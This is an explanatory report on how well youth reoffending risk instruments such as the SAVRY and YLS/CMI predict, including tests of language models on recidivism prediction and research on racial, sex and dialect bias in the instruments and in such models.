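The usual measure of order is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen child who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen child who did not:

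AUC = (pairs in which the reoffender scored higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Four children reoffended and six did not, so there are 24 ways to pair a reoffender with a child who did not reoffend. Child 10 scored higher than all six of the children who did not reoffend, child 8 scored higher than five of them, child 6 higher than four and child 2 higher than one. The reoffender had the higher score in 16 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 16/24, or 0.67. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a form that scored every reoffender above every other child would have an AUC of 1. Researchers in this field commonly treat an AUC of about 0.64 as a medium effect and 0.71 as a large one. Both forms rank the children in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.67.

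Predictions are well calibrated when the stated risks match how often children reoffend. Form A's percentages add up to 400, so it predicts four reoffenders, and there were four. Form B's add up to 725, so it predicts more than seven. A judge reading Form B would think that even the lowest-risk child was as likely as not to reoffend. Testing calibration properly requires hundreds of children, because the analyst has to check, for example, whether about 30 in 100 of those rated near 30 per cent reoffend.

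Most youth risk instruments assign a risk level without giving a percentage. An agency can still check what share of children at each level reoffend, and whether those rates differ enough to justify treating the children differently.

### Reviews of the youth instruments

On average, these instruments' scores predict reoffending better than guessing. By 2007, 28 studies had tested 28 youth instruments, which predicted reoffending about as well as the forms for adults. Brief forms did somewhat worse than longer ones, but the evidence was too limited to be sure. Olver, Stockdale and Wormith (2009), in *Risk Assessment with Young Offenders*, combined 44 studies of three kinds of instrument: the SAVRY, the YLS/CMI and its relatives, and a checklist of psychopathic traits. The three kinds were about equally accurate at predicting general, violent and non-violent reoffending. They did worst on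 sexual reoffending, which none of them was designed to predict.

*Risk and needs assessment regarding reoffending in adolescents*, the main review by the Swedish agency SBU, drew on 41 studies from 11 countries that reported AUCs. Including two interview studies of professionals, the review covered 21,698 young people, 82 per cent of them boys. The reviewers had moderate confidence that the instruments reach an AUC of at least 0.65, the lowest value they considered useful in practice.

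They were much less confident about how well the instruments sort children into risk levels. They had low confidence that an instrument gives a low rating to at least 71 per cent of the young people who don't reoffend, and very low confidence that it gives a high rating to at least 56 per cent of those who do. Few studies reported these figures, and those that did were small. Low scores therefore have somewhat better support than high ones, which suits reformers who wanted a reason to leave low-risk children alone but is a poor basis for locking a child up.

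Results also vary widely between studies, which averages don't show. In 13 reports on the SAVRY, the AUC for violence ranged from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.87, which is very good. The individual estimates were imprecise, and the highest had an uncertainty range of 0.62 to 1.00. Differences in the young people, in how assessors used the form and in how researchers counted reoffending did not explain the spread. A court that adopts the SAVRY therefore can't tell from the published studies where in this range its own results will fall.

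### Nine instruments in everyday use

Baird's study is useful here because it tested the forms as ordinary staff had filled them in. Its results for young people on probation or under court supervision included:

| Form | Low | Moderate | High | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 5% | 14% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Solano County, boys | 19% | 48% | 64% | 0.68 |
| Virginia | 11% | 27% | 42% | 0.68 |
| Georgia | 25% | 52% | 58% | 0.64 |
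| Arizona courts | 13% | 22% | 29% | 0.62 |
| Florida | 30% | 44% | 52% | 0.59 and 0.63 |
| YLS/CMI, Nebraska | 18% | 23% | 25% | 0.55 |

The percentages are the share of children at each level who had a new adjudication within twelve months. Florida has two AUCs because its form produces separate scores for offence history and social history.

Baird and colleagues judged that only the first three forms in the table separated the levels well. In Georgia the gap between low and high looks large, but staff rated 77 per cent of the young people low and only 4 per cent high. In Nebraska, 18 per cent of probationers rated low on the YLS/CMI had a new adjudication, compared with 23 per cent of those rated moderate, like Dean, and 25 per cent of those rated high. A Nebraska judge would have learned almost nothing about Dean's risk from his rating.

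The researchers then used the agencies' data to build shorter forms, keeping only items with a clear statistical link to reoffending. Florida's existing form rated 66 per cent of boys on probation as low risk, and 31 per cent of those boys had a new adjudication. A 12-item replacement rated 22 per cent as low risk, and 20 per cent of those boys had a new adjudication. The researchers tested the replacement on about 10,000 boys whose records they had not used to build it. In Arizona's secure facilities, reoffending rates for the low, moderate and high groups were 31, 45 and 47 per cent under the existing form and 18, 38 and 61 per cent under the new one. That improvement is less certain, because the researchers built and tested the form on the same young people. The short forms did not noticeably improve on the existing ones for Oregon or for Solano County's boys.

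### The advisory board's objections

The report includes a rebuttal by Jennifer Skeem and four other members of the study's advisory board. They argued that the study could not distinguish a bad form from a good form that staff had scored badly. Other published research had reported better results for the YLS/CMI. Poor scoring could explain the Nebraska results, because the probation officers there usually disagreed with the expert.

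They also objected to judging forms by the gaps between levels. Those gaps depend partly on how common reoffending is, which ranged from 11 per cent to 51 per cent across the sites, while the AUC does not. Where the researchers had tested a short form on fresh cases, its AUC averaged only about 0.02 higher than the longer form's. The researchers had changed both the items and the cut-offs, so better cut-offs alone might explain the short forms' wider gaps.

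Skeem and her co-authors suspect that all sensible risk assessment instruments soon reach the same limit on accuracy. They cite an experiment in which researchers printed the items of four established instruments on strips of paper, shook them in a coffee can and drew strips at random to make four new instruments. The new instruments predicted reoffending as well as the originals. Skeem and her co-authors also cite a review of 28 studies in which nine validated instruments, some based on formulas and others on guided judgment, all had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71.

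Baird and colleagues replied that agencies act on risk levels, and that an AUC doesn't account for how many children fall into each level or how often they reoffend. They argued that if cut-offs were the only problem, Florida should already have solved it, because researchers had validated its form several times. Of the forms they studied, only Georgia's improved much when they changed the cut-offs alone.

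Each side is right about a different use of the form. The short forms rank children about as well as the long ones. But an officer deciding which boys can do without close supervision needs a low-risk group that really is low risk, and Florida's form did not provide one. Both sides agreed that an agency must check the risk levels on its own children. The study contrasted this with a foundation-funded guide that had told agencies they could skip local validation if an instrument had already been validated in three other places.

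Several people on both sides of this argument had a stake in the instruments. Skeem disclosed that three members of her group had ties to a form in the study, and said that Baird had helped create Solano County's forms. Baird's team replied that their non-profit organisation had put those forms in the public domain and did not promote them. The two sides also disagreed about a New York test of Virginia's form, run by the company behind it. Baird's team quoted its finding that arrest rates for young people rated moderate and high risk differed by only 3.8 percentage points, and Skeem's group complained that this was the least favourable of 20 comparisons. An agency should therefore look for tests by people with no stake in the form and read the full results. This dispute does not show how much developers' studies overstate accuracy in general.

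### New places and older children

A form fitted to one group of children picks up some chance patterns, so it is less accurate for another group. Researchers call this shrinkage. It was small when Baird's team built a form on one part of a state's caseload and tested it on the rest, but using a form in another state brings further problems. Florida's form came from research in Washington State, and some of its items had almost no correlation with reoffending among Florida's probationers. The correlation was 0.00 for both earlier weapon referrals and escapes from custody. Few probationers have a record of either, though such items may be useful for young people leaving secure facilities.

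The place can also change what a score means. Suppose a county uses Form A from the table above, but its police and courts record half as many offences as the police and courts where the form was built. The form might still rank the children as well as before, with an AUC of 0.67, but all its percentages would be about twice as high as they should be. Skeem's group noted that a high-risk case in one agency may be only average in another.

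Accuracy also depends on staff. Virginia was still introducing its form during the study, and fewer than a fifth of its cases had a score. Baird's team suspected that recently trained staff were taking extra care, and expected Virginia's results to become more like those in Florida and New York.

Forecasts about adolescents also go out of date. If Dean drops his two friends with police records next month, today's assessment will overstate his risk, and if he leaves the football club, it may understate it. Most of Baird's follow-up lasted a year, and SBU accepted studies with as little as six months. Olver and colleagues noted that reviews of adult instruments had an average follow-up of about five years, much longer than the youth studies. There is reasonable evidence for using a score to plan Dean's next year, but much less for using it to predict what he will be like at twenty.

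Regular reassessment is the obvious remedy, but there is little direct evidence that a new score predicts better than the old one. Skeem's group said designers of the longer instruments still had to show this, by testing whether a fall in a child's score is followed by less offending. Baird's study could not test it because the Florida and Virginia databases did not separate first assessments from later ones. Two other board members, James Howell and Aron Shlonsky, recommended rescoring risk only after a new offence but reviewing a child's needs at least every 30 days. They also advised agencies to revalidate the instrument every few years, since policing and court practice change too.

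### Language models and criminal records

The first tests of language models as predictors of reoffending used adult records from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, gave short descriptions of defendants to models built by the AI company Anthropic. They chose the task to show how a potentially harmful ability can appear unnoticed as models grow, and did not think anyone should use a language model to predict reoffending.

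Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open models on 1,000 of the same defendants. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, charge and record, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The models were no more accurate than members of the public recruited online, but on average they came within two percentage points of COMPAS, without any training for the task. They also predicted more reoffenders than there were, while COMPAS and the human volunteers got the overall number about right. Adding a photograph raised the models' accuracy, but Mallari and colleagues doubt that the models learned anything from the faces. They think the presence of any image changed how the models answered.

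The nearest thing to a test on juveniles appeared in January 2026. Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, used a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. They took 1,412 young people with a criminal history and turned 27 facts about each, recorded between 1997 and 2002, into a short text. Models then had to say whether the person would be arrested again within three years, as 28 per cent were. Four commercial models gave these shares of correct answers:

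| Model | Plain question | Asked to reason first | Reasoning, plus 30 solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 71% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 49% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 34% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 53% | 57% |

Answering "no" every time would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, and none of these results beats that. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "no" every time and scored 71 per cent. The wording made a large difference, since the same model could be right about half or about 70 per cent of the time depending on the prompt. Some small open models did a little better, and the best reached 77 per cent, but Chun and colleagues used only 150 cases for each combination of model and prompt, which leaves a margin of error of about seven points either way. Having models argue the case as prosecutor, defence and judge took at least eleven times as much computing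 and did not noticeably improve on the best plain answers. The models' stated confidence had no relationship to whether they were right, so asking a model how sure it is would not help an officer judge its prediction.

Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, asked GPT-4o mini whether 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C. would reoffend, and it predicted that none would. They then showed it pairs of defendants, asked which one was more likely to reoffend, and turned the answers into a risk score for each person. The score did not improve on the predictions a statistical model could make from the same facts. GPT-4o mini gave most weight to past arrests and convictions, which are generally a sensible guide to reoffending but were not in this group. Age was the most useful predictor,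 though a weak one.

These models are all well behind those now available, and current ones would probably follow the instructions better and make fewer careless mistakes. But a better model can't find information missing from the facts, and a child's next year depends on events that nobody has recorded yet, such as who moves in next door. Chun and colleagues also trained ordinary statistical models on their data, and the best reached an AUC of only 0.66, close to the ceiling that Skeem's group described.

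Written text may contain more information than a checklist. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports that AI measurements of written exchanges between residents of low-security correctional facilities strongly predicted who returned to crime, in a setting with few other useful data. This is the most favourable result for language models, but the model only turned text into measurements. The forecast came from comparing those measurements with what residents later did, and an officer who asks a chatbot a question has no such comparison.

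### Whether the stated risk is the right size

The evidence is discouraging whether an officer asks a chatbot for a percentage or accepts a phrase such as "a fairly high risk". *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on many prediction tasks without giving them examples. The models often ranked people usefully, but on a given task their percentages were often consistently too high or consistently too low, as with Form B. The two tests on defendants show the same problem, with too many predicted reoffenders in Florida and none in Washington.

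*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well seven small open models express risk in words. One of them, R1 7B, scored 0.96 for consistency when describing how likely something was, but only 0.18 for calibration. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.78 for calibration. A model that always uses the same phrase for the same case can seem dependable to an officer even if the phrase is wrong every time.

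Language models have done better in a different field. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and their estimates were off by an average of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the models were given the other agents' success rates. The equivalent for Dean would be to tell the model how often similar boys in his county had reoffended. An agency that has those figures has already done much of the work of local validation, and could also use them without a language model.

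### Compared with unaided opinion

The best argument for asking a chatbot about Dean is that the officer would otherwise rely on her own opinion. Nobody knows how accurate such opinions are. SBU looked for studies of young people assessed without a structured instrument, but the few it found were too different to combine, and it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The limited evidence is discouraging. Most of the Cambridge-Somerville experts' predictions of delinquency were wrong, and social workers in England varied widely in how well they predicted what would follow a referral.

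The Florida test also supports this argument. Mallari and colleagues compared the models with the majority vote of 20 people on each defendant, and a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. A model that matches the vote may therefore be more accurate than a single officer who sees only the same few lines. But Dean's officer has met him and his mother, and knows that the coach drives him home. This knowledge may help or mislead the officer, and the Florida data can't show which, because nobody in the test had met the defendants.

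Psychologists have compared statistical rules with personal judgment since the 1950s. Given the same facts, a simple rule usually does as well as an expert or better. This is partly because the rule applies the same weights every time, and people chose those weights by checking them against outcomes. The weights need not be precise. Baird's team found that adding up simple points worked about as well as complicated statistics.

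Unlike a statistical rule, a language model does not apply fixed weights to the facts about Dean. It might stress the punch in one answer and the football club in the next, and nobody has adjusted it to the outcomes of children in his county. Its answer is closer to an opinion from a widely read stranger, so the research in favour of statistical rules does not cover it. The tests on defendants do not cover it either, because they forced models to answer yes or no or to choose between two people. There appears to be no published test that compares free-text answers about individual children with what the children later did. Such answers are also hard to test. For example, no later event could disprove the statement that Dean "shows some concerning signs but has real strengths".

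Many officers could also use something better than either opinion. Solano County's form for boys has ten items on a single page:

- the boy's age at first referral, his number of referrals and how many were for violence;
- placements outside the home, and earlier abuse or neglect;
- school, drugs and friends;
- supervision at home, and crime among his parents or siblings.

The one-page form was one of the three best in the study. When Baird's team reconstructed its scores from records in Florida and Georgia, the form separated the risk levels at least as well as the much longer forms those states used. An officer who has time to type Dean's story into a chatbot also has time to fill in this form, so the chatbot should be compared with the form. A teacher worried about a violent essay has no such form, so in her case it is fair to compare the chatbot with unaided opinion.

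### What a proper test would involve

To test a chatbot's answers about children, an agency would first have to settle on one model and record its exact version and settings. A newer version with the same average accuracy is not a safe substitute. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and notes that equally accurate models often make different predictions about the same person. After an update, a child could go from low to high risk even though the overall test results had not changed.

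The wording of the question must also stay the same, because changing the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 48 to 71 per cent. The question should ask for a number, which the agency can check against outcomes.

Every officer would have to supply the same facts in the same order and note any that were missing. Pasting in a whole file and letting the model find what matters is riskier. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes through a family's case notes but could not reliably pick out the notes that related to the goals of the case. The models had more difficulty with this as cases became more complex.

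The agency would then choose an outcome, such as a new adjudication for violence within twelve months, and state what help or supervision the forecast assumes. If it left out that assumption, it could repeat the mistake Zhang and Coston found in the models' prediction code and conclude that boys who did well because of a mentor had never needed one.

The agency could avoid waiting a year for results by running the fixed question on old files, cut off at the date of the original decision, and comparing the answers with what happened next. Lowe and colleagues ran almost 100,000 pairs of defendants through GPT-4o mini for six dollars. Finding enough children with known outcomes is harder. With 200 children, 50 of whom reoffended, a measured AUC of 0.65 would have a margin of about 0.09 either way, so the true figure could be close to guessing or better than any form in Baird's study. Reducing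 the margin to 0.03 takes about 2,000 children. The agency should also compare the model with a one-page form and with answering "no" for everyone, and check its accuracy separately for boys, girls and each racial group.

By then the agency would have a fixed list of facts, a fixed question and a tested way of turning the answers into risk levels. Together these would make up a youth risk instrument that uses a language model, and the test results would apply only to that instrument. If Dean's officer added a sentence about how worried she was, or put the question to a different chatbot on her phone, she would again be relying on an untested opinion.

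## Differences by race, ethnicity and sex

An instrument can predict well on average and still work badly for one group of children. Most published AUCs pool boys with girls and Black children with white ones, so they can't settle an argument about fairness. Such arguments also tend to run together four separate questions:

- Do the items mean the same thing in every group, so that two children with the same problems get the same ratings?
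- Do the scores predict equally well, so that "high risk" goes with the same rate of reoffending in every group?
- Do the mistakes fall evenly, so that children who will stay out of trouble are equally likely to get a high rating whatever their group?
- Does using the instrument change which children officials treat harshly, compared with what they did before?

Researchers call it test bias when a score works differently in different groups, and disparate impact when using an instrument leads to harsher outcomes for one group. Either can occur without the other. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) describes a pretrial tool for adults in Indiana that showed test bias by race, but the racial gap in release decisions did not widen when courts there adopted it.

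### Whether the items mean the same thing

If officers rated a white boy's friends "high" on the SAVRY only when two of them had police records, but a Black boy's friends "high" when one did, the same rating would stand for different facts. Cohn, Perrault and colleagues (2024), in *The structured assessment of violence risk in youth demonstrates measurement invariance*, tested for this difference in forms that probation officers in several states had filled in for 687 Black and 361 white young people. Their method treats a child's risk as a hidden quantity that all the items reflect. They checked whether officers moved Black and white children from "low" to "moderate", and from "moderate" to "high", at the same level of that quantity.

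Officers rated children of different races alike when their underlying risk was the same, on every item except community disorganisation, which describes the child's neighbourhood rather than the child's behaviour. Cohn and colleagues suggest dropping that item or giving it less weight in the final rating. Their result is reassuring about single items, but the method would miss a bias spread evenly across all of them. If officers rated Black children slightly too high on everything, the estimate of underlying risk would be higher for those children and no single item would stand out.

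*Probation Officer Assessments of Risk When the Youth Look Different* (Munoz, Perrault and Vincent, 2020) used SAVRY ratings of 1,308 young people by 137 officers in five states to examine whether it mattered if the officer and the young person were of the same race or ethnicity. Being of the same race or ethnicity affected how much weight officers gave to five of the 24 risk items, but not the final risk level. This is evidence against officers going easy on their own group, though it can't rule out a bias that Black and white officers share.

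### Whether scores predict equally well

Lawson and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 54 validation studies of juvenile instruments. Of these, 24 compared racial and ethnic groups, and on average the instruments predicted reoffending about equally well for each group. In some studies of the YLS/CMI, children of colour had higher average scores than white children, but the form was about as accurate for both. A gap in average scores does not prove bias, because even a perfect form would produce one if one group reoffended more or if police caught its members more often.

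Some individual studies have found differences between groups. *Risk Assessment and Juvenile Justice* reports that an extra point on the YLS/CMI meant a different increase in the risk of reoffending for Black and white young people. *Predictive Bias in Juvenile Risk Assessment* (2022) tested Florida's form, the Positive Achievement Change Tool (PACT), on young people who had completed probation. Its predictions came true at similar rates across groups, but Black and Hispanic boys had the highest rates of rearrest and were the most likely to score low and then be rearrested.

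*Racial Differences in Juvenile Recidivism Rates for Youth with Low Dynamic Risk* (Williams, 2026), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, used Florida records on 2,373 young people whose answers about school, friends, family, drugs, attitudes and aggression put them in the lowest third for risk. Within a year, 51 per cent of the Black children had a new arrest, adjudication or placement, compared with 39 per cent of the white children. After Williams adjusted for offence history, family problems, neighbourhood and other recorded differences, the gap narrowed to ten percentage points (53 per cent against 43), with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 15 points.

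Because the data did not include Florida's official risk level, Williams divided the scores into thirds and called the lowest third "low risk". These groups separated the children poorly, with 47 per cent of the low group, 55 per cent of the moderate group and 54 per cent of the high group returning to the system. The data also left out anyone with fewer than four assessments, which probably removed many children who had only brief contact with the courts. The gap may therefore be a different size among the children whom Florida itself rates low.

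The cause of the gap matters more than its size, because the two main explanations call for opposite remedies. If Black children in this group offend more, their scores are too low, and an analyst who wanted equal predictions would raise them. Williams suspects that closer police attention and harsher responses to the same conduct explain at least part of the gap. In that case, raising the scores would put Black children under more supervision because police already watch them more. Arrest records, the usual outcome in these studies, can't show which explanation is right.

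### Equal scores, unequal errors

Suppose an agency rates 1,000 children in each of two groups. In both groups, 60 per cent of the children rated high reoffend and 20 per cent of those rated low do, so a rating means the same thing whichever group a child belongs to. The groups differ only in how many children get the high rating:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
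| Rated high and do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Rated low | 500 | 800 |
| Rated low and reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Rated low and do not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Share of all children who reoffend | 40% | 28% |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |
| False-negative rate | 100 of 400, or 25% | 160 of 280, or 57% |

The false-positive rate is the share of high ratings among children who do not reoffend. It differs from the share of high ratings that turn out wrong, which is 40 per cent in both groups. Among children who do not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. The agency misses more than half of the children in group B who reoffend, but only a quarter of those in group A.

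No one has made an arithmetical mistake or used a biased formula here. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-rated children who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders who had a high rating. Then:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

The false-positive rate is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33 per cent, for group A and 0.389 × 0.667 × 0.429, or 11 per cent, for group B. If v is the same in both groups but p is not, the false-positive rates can match only if s differs, which means that the agency catches a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. The only exception is a form that never wrongly flags anyone.

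The agency could force the false-positive rates to match, but the ratings would then no longer mean the same thing for both groups. If it moved 333 of group A's 500 high-rated children, picked at random, into the low category, group A's false-positive rate would fall to 11 per cent. But 36 per cent of its "low-risk" children would reoffend, compared with 20 per cent in group B. An agency with detailed scores could use them to choose which children to move, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

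The best-known public dispute over risk scores was largely about this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared error rates for COMPAS, the commercial tool used in Broward County, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Researchers who disagreed thought the right test was whether a score predicted equally well for Black and white defendants. Which test is better depends on the decision. The false-positive rate is the natural measure of unfairness to a boy held in detention who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who reads "low risk" on a report needs the words to mean the same thing for every child.

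### The SAVRY and computer models in Catalonia

Tolan, Miron and colleagues (2019), in *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness*, found a similar conflict among real children. They used records of 855 young people who had finished a sentence in Catalonia in 2010 and whom professionals had assessed with the SAVRY, and checked who had reoffended by the end of 2015. They compared three kinds of prediction: the sum of the SAVRY's 24 risk items, the assessor's final judgment, and statistical models trained on the records.

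The models ranked young people by risk somewhat better than the two SAVRY methods. The best model had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the summed SAVRY scores and 0.66 for the assessors' judgments. But among those who did not reoffend, the models wrongly classed foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. The two SAVRY methods had fairly similar false-positive rates for Spaniards and for foreigners as a whole. Both were uneven for young people of Maghrebi (north-west African) origin, and the assessors' judgments had less even false-positive rates than the summed scores.

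The difference comes largely from reoffending rates, which were 32 per cent for Spaniards, 46 per cent for foreigners and 55 per cent for the Maghrebi group. The models learned and applied these patterns, but the SAVRY totals hardly reflected them, since foreigners scored on average only one point higher out of a possible 48. That kept the errors even, but the same score probably indicated different risks in different groups, because their scores were nearly the same while their reoffending rates were quite different. Tolan and colleagues did not measure this. The rates are also an imperfect measure, because they count rearrests, which stricter policing of a minority would inflate, and because they include every kind of offence, while the SAVRY is meant to predict violence.

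Deleting nationality from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other facts, such as a young person's record, are correlated with it. Even models trained only on SAVRY items, which don't mention nationality, treated Maghrebi youths unevenly. *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) tested two stronger methods. One duplicated training records until the groups had equal reoffending rates, which lowered the AUC by about 0.01. The other removed information about group membership, which lowered it by about 0.06. Both methods narrowed the gaps but did not reliably close them. In some tests the correction went too far, and errors began to fall more heavily on girls, who made up a small part of the data. The paper uses these methods to trace the causes of the gaps and does not recommend them as a solution.

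### Girls and boys

In the Catalan records, 20 per cent of girls reoffended, compared with 40 per cent of boys. Pusch and Reisig (2018), in *Gender and Risk Assessment in Juvenile Offenders*, analysed studies of girls and boys separately and concluded that the YLS/CMI works about equally well for both. This means the form ranks girls against other girls about as well as boys against other boys, but a girl and a boy with the same score may still have quite different chances of reoffending.

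The YLS/CMI manual sets risk bands separately for each sex, so a girl rated "high" is high-risk compared with other girls. A judge who reads the rating as an absolute forecast, and who has mostly seen boys with that label, may overestimate how dangerous she is.

Assessors in Catalonia knew that most of the research behind the SAVRY concerned boys, and its manual identifies items that may apply differently to girls. Their final judgments wrongly flagged girls somewhat less often than boys. The gap was much larger with Miron's models. A standard statistical model given demographic facts and criminal history wrongly classed boys as reoffenders three or four times as often as girls.

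A girl's risk rating can also be accurate but based on the wrong factors. *SAVRY risk assessment in Spanish young female offenders* (2024) covers 179 young people in closed centres, about 31 of them girls. In their final ratings of girls, the assessors relied on factors usually associated with violence in boys rather than those more closely linked to violence in girls, such as past abuse and self-harm. The finding is tentative because there were so few girls, but it matters for treatment. If a girl's violence began after someone abused her, a plan focused on her delinquent friends may not address what she most needs.

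Solano County uses separate forms for boys and girls, which is a workable answer to some of these problems. Few people would accept separate forms by race, which would add or subtract points because a child is Black and would invite a discrimination claim.

### What happened when agencies adopted the forms

Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on whether using risk instruments changed racial and ethnic disparities in legal decisions. By their count, ten found no effect on disparities, eight found a benefit and three found signs of harm. In one of those three, white probationers in Kansas with low scores received longer sentences than Black probationers with similar scores, the opposite of what critics fear. In another, Black defendants in Kentucky more often had to post money for their release. In the third, disparities grew in the Virginia courts that used a sentencing tool most.

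The eight findings labeled beneficial are weaker than that label suggests. Only two clearly showed the gap between groups narrowing in practice, one among young people in Oregon and one among adults in Texas. Another simulated what would have happened if Minnesota's prisons had followed their tool more closely. In two others, one of them also a simulation, white defendants gained more than Black defendants. A study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found similar falls in detention for both races. The last two followed only minority defendants, so they could not measure a gap. The review's main conclusion, that there is no strong evidence of instruments widening disparities, still holds, but its claim that over a third of the articles showed instruments reducing disparities is less well supported.

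About a quarter of the articles concern young people:

| Place and period | Decision | What researchers found | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1990–91 and 1996–97 | Detention | Less detention overall and a smaller racial gap | Weak |
| Florida, 2006–08 | Disposition | The form's effect did not differ by race | Moderate |
| New Jersey, 2007–09 | Detention | The form's effect did not differ by race | Moderate |
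| Allegheny County, 2007–10 | Detention | Similar falls for Black and white youths | Weak |
| Louisiana, 2008 | Detention | About as many Black youths detained as before | Weak |
| Florida, 2012–15 | Disposition | Black youths more often received a harsher disposition than the guidelines recommended | Strong |

The Oregon, New Jersey and Allegheny studies looked at a reform programme that also created alternatives to detention, so their results may not be due to the form. Of the 21 articles, Lawson and colleagues rated six strong, seven moderate and eight weak. Many did not report how large the gap was before the agency adopted the form, or did not adjust for differences such as prior record. In some places staff had assessed only some of the people they should have. Every study was American, most dealt with decisions before trial, and none involved a structured professional judgment instrument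 such as the SAVRY. The review therefore has no evidence on whether the SAVRY changes who gets locked up, although there is reasonable evidence about how evenly its items and ratings work across groups.

Lawson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evidence is sufficient to support the use of these instruments, particularly short pretrial forms. Vincent, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote the guidebook that advises agencies on adopting instruments and was on the teams behind both SAVRY studies of race. The same foundation paid for the review and published the guidebook. Independent replications would be valuable, although these ties don't make the results wrong and the review is open about its weak studies. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a plain-language version for agencies, advises them to use only instruments that researchers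 have validated for the racial and ethnic groups they serve.

### What critics and defenders disagree about

Critics object first to the information used to calculate a score. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes that a criminal record can carry forward earlier unjust treatment by the courts and other institutions. It quotes the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who argues that actuarial assessment confirms an impression that the system is "rigged against the poor". *Community Context and Risk Assessment* (2025), by two criminologists in Florida, extends the argument to young people, citing research on assaults in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than their white co-defendants. A Black boy arrested in such a case has a worse record than the white boy who was involved but not arrested. According to an article on JJIE, a juvenile justice news site, questions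 about school suspensions and relatives with gang ties may also carry racial bias. Good validation results don't answer these objections, because uneven policing distorts both the offence histories and the follow-up records used for validation.

Defenders reply that these influences also affect decisions made without a form. The officer still sees the boy's record, school file and face, and nobody can check how much each counted. The later Florida study supports this point, because the harsher treatment of Black youths appeared where courts went above the recommended disposition. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* presents risk instruments as a way to reduce imprisonment without endangering the public. An earlier review, which Lawson and colleagues updated, found six studies of placements. In five, fewer people from minority groups were placed in restrictive settings after an agency adopted a form,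 but the gap with white people narrowed in only two.

Much of the dispute depends on that difference. If an instrument keeps 50 Black boys and 60 white boys out of detention, the Black boys are better off, but the disparity may still grow. Someone who cares most about how many children are locked up will call this progress, while someone who cares about equal treatment may not. The defenders' comparison with unaided judgment is fair when an agency uses scores to release children or leave them alone. It is less persuasive when a high score, based partly on past arrests, gives the agency a reason for custody that it would not otherwise have had.

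*Community Context and Risk Assessment* also warns against condemning the instruments outright, since few studies have tested the critics' claims directly. Among the 2,877 young people it analysed, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood did not by itself predict rearrest, but it strengthened the link between past detention and rearrest. Some items may also be fairer than others. *Moving toward equitable juvenile justice risk assessments for adolescents* (2026) drew themes from interviews with 22 caregivers and 21 adolescents about what leads to offending, then tested the main ones on 1,354 young people. Delinquent friends and "moral disengagement", a habit of excusing harm to others, predicted later rule-breaking about equally well across groups, with AUCs of at least 0.70. More complex neural networks did no better. JJIE's list of suspect questions also includes friends, so an item can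 raise reasonable suspicion and still pass a statistical test.

### Names and dialect in language models

Because a language model has no list of items to compare across groups, researchers keep the facts the same, change one detail that signals race or sex, and see whether the answer changes. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation that reviews technology for families and schools, tested AI assistants made for teachers this way, asking for behaviour plans for pupils whose names suggested they were Black or white. The plans tended to be more punitive for pupils with Black-sounding names and more supportive for pupils with white-sounding names. A teacher could not have seen this difference from one pupil's plan.

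Removing a child's name may not be enough, because the way the child speaks can also signal race. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English without mentioning the writer's race. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted about 69 per cent of speakers of African American English and about 62 per cent of speakers of standard American English. The newer models tested were mostly positive when asked directly about Black people, so direct questions would not have revealed the problem.

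Those models are now several generations old. In 2025 a team including Hofmann ran a similar experiment with newer models and German regional dialects, and again found negative associations that carried over into the models' decisions. Unlike in the earlier experiment, telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them text written in it. Neither experiment concerns children or shows how a current model responds to African American English in a long case file. But a model might judge a boy differently if an officer's notes quote him as saying "I ain't did nothing" than if they say that he denied the allegation. A note-taking tool that transcribes meetings will preserve the boy's own words every time.

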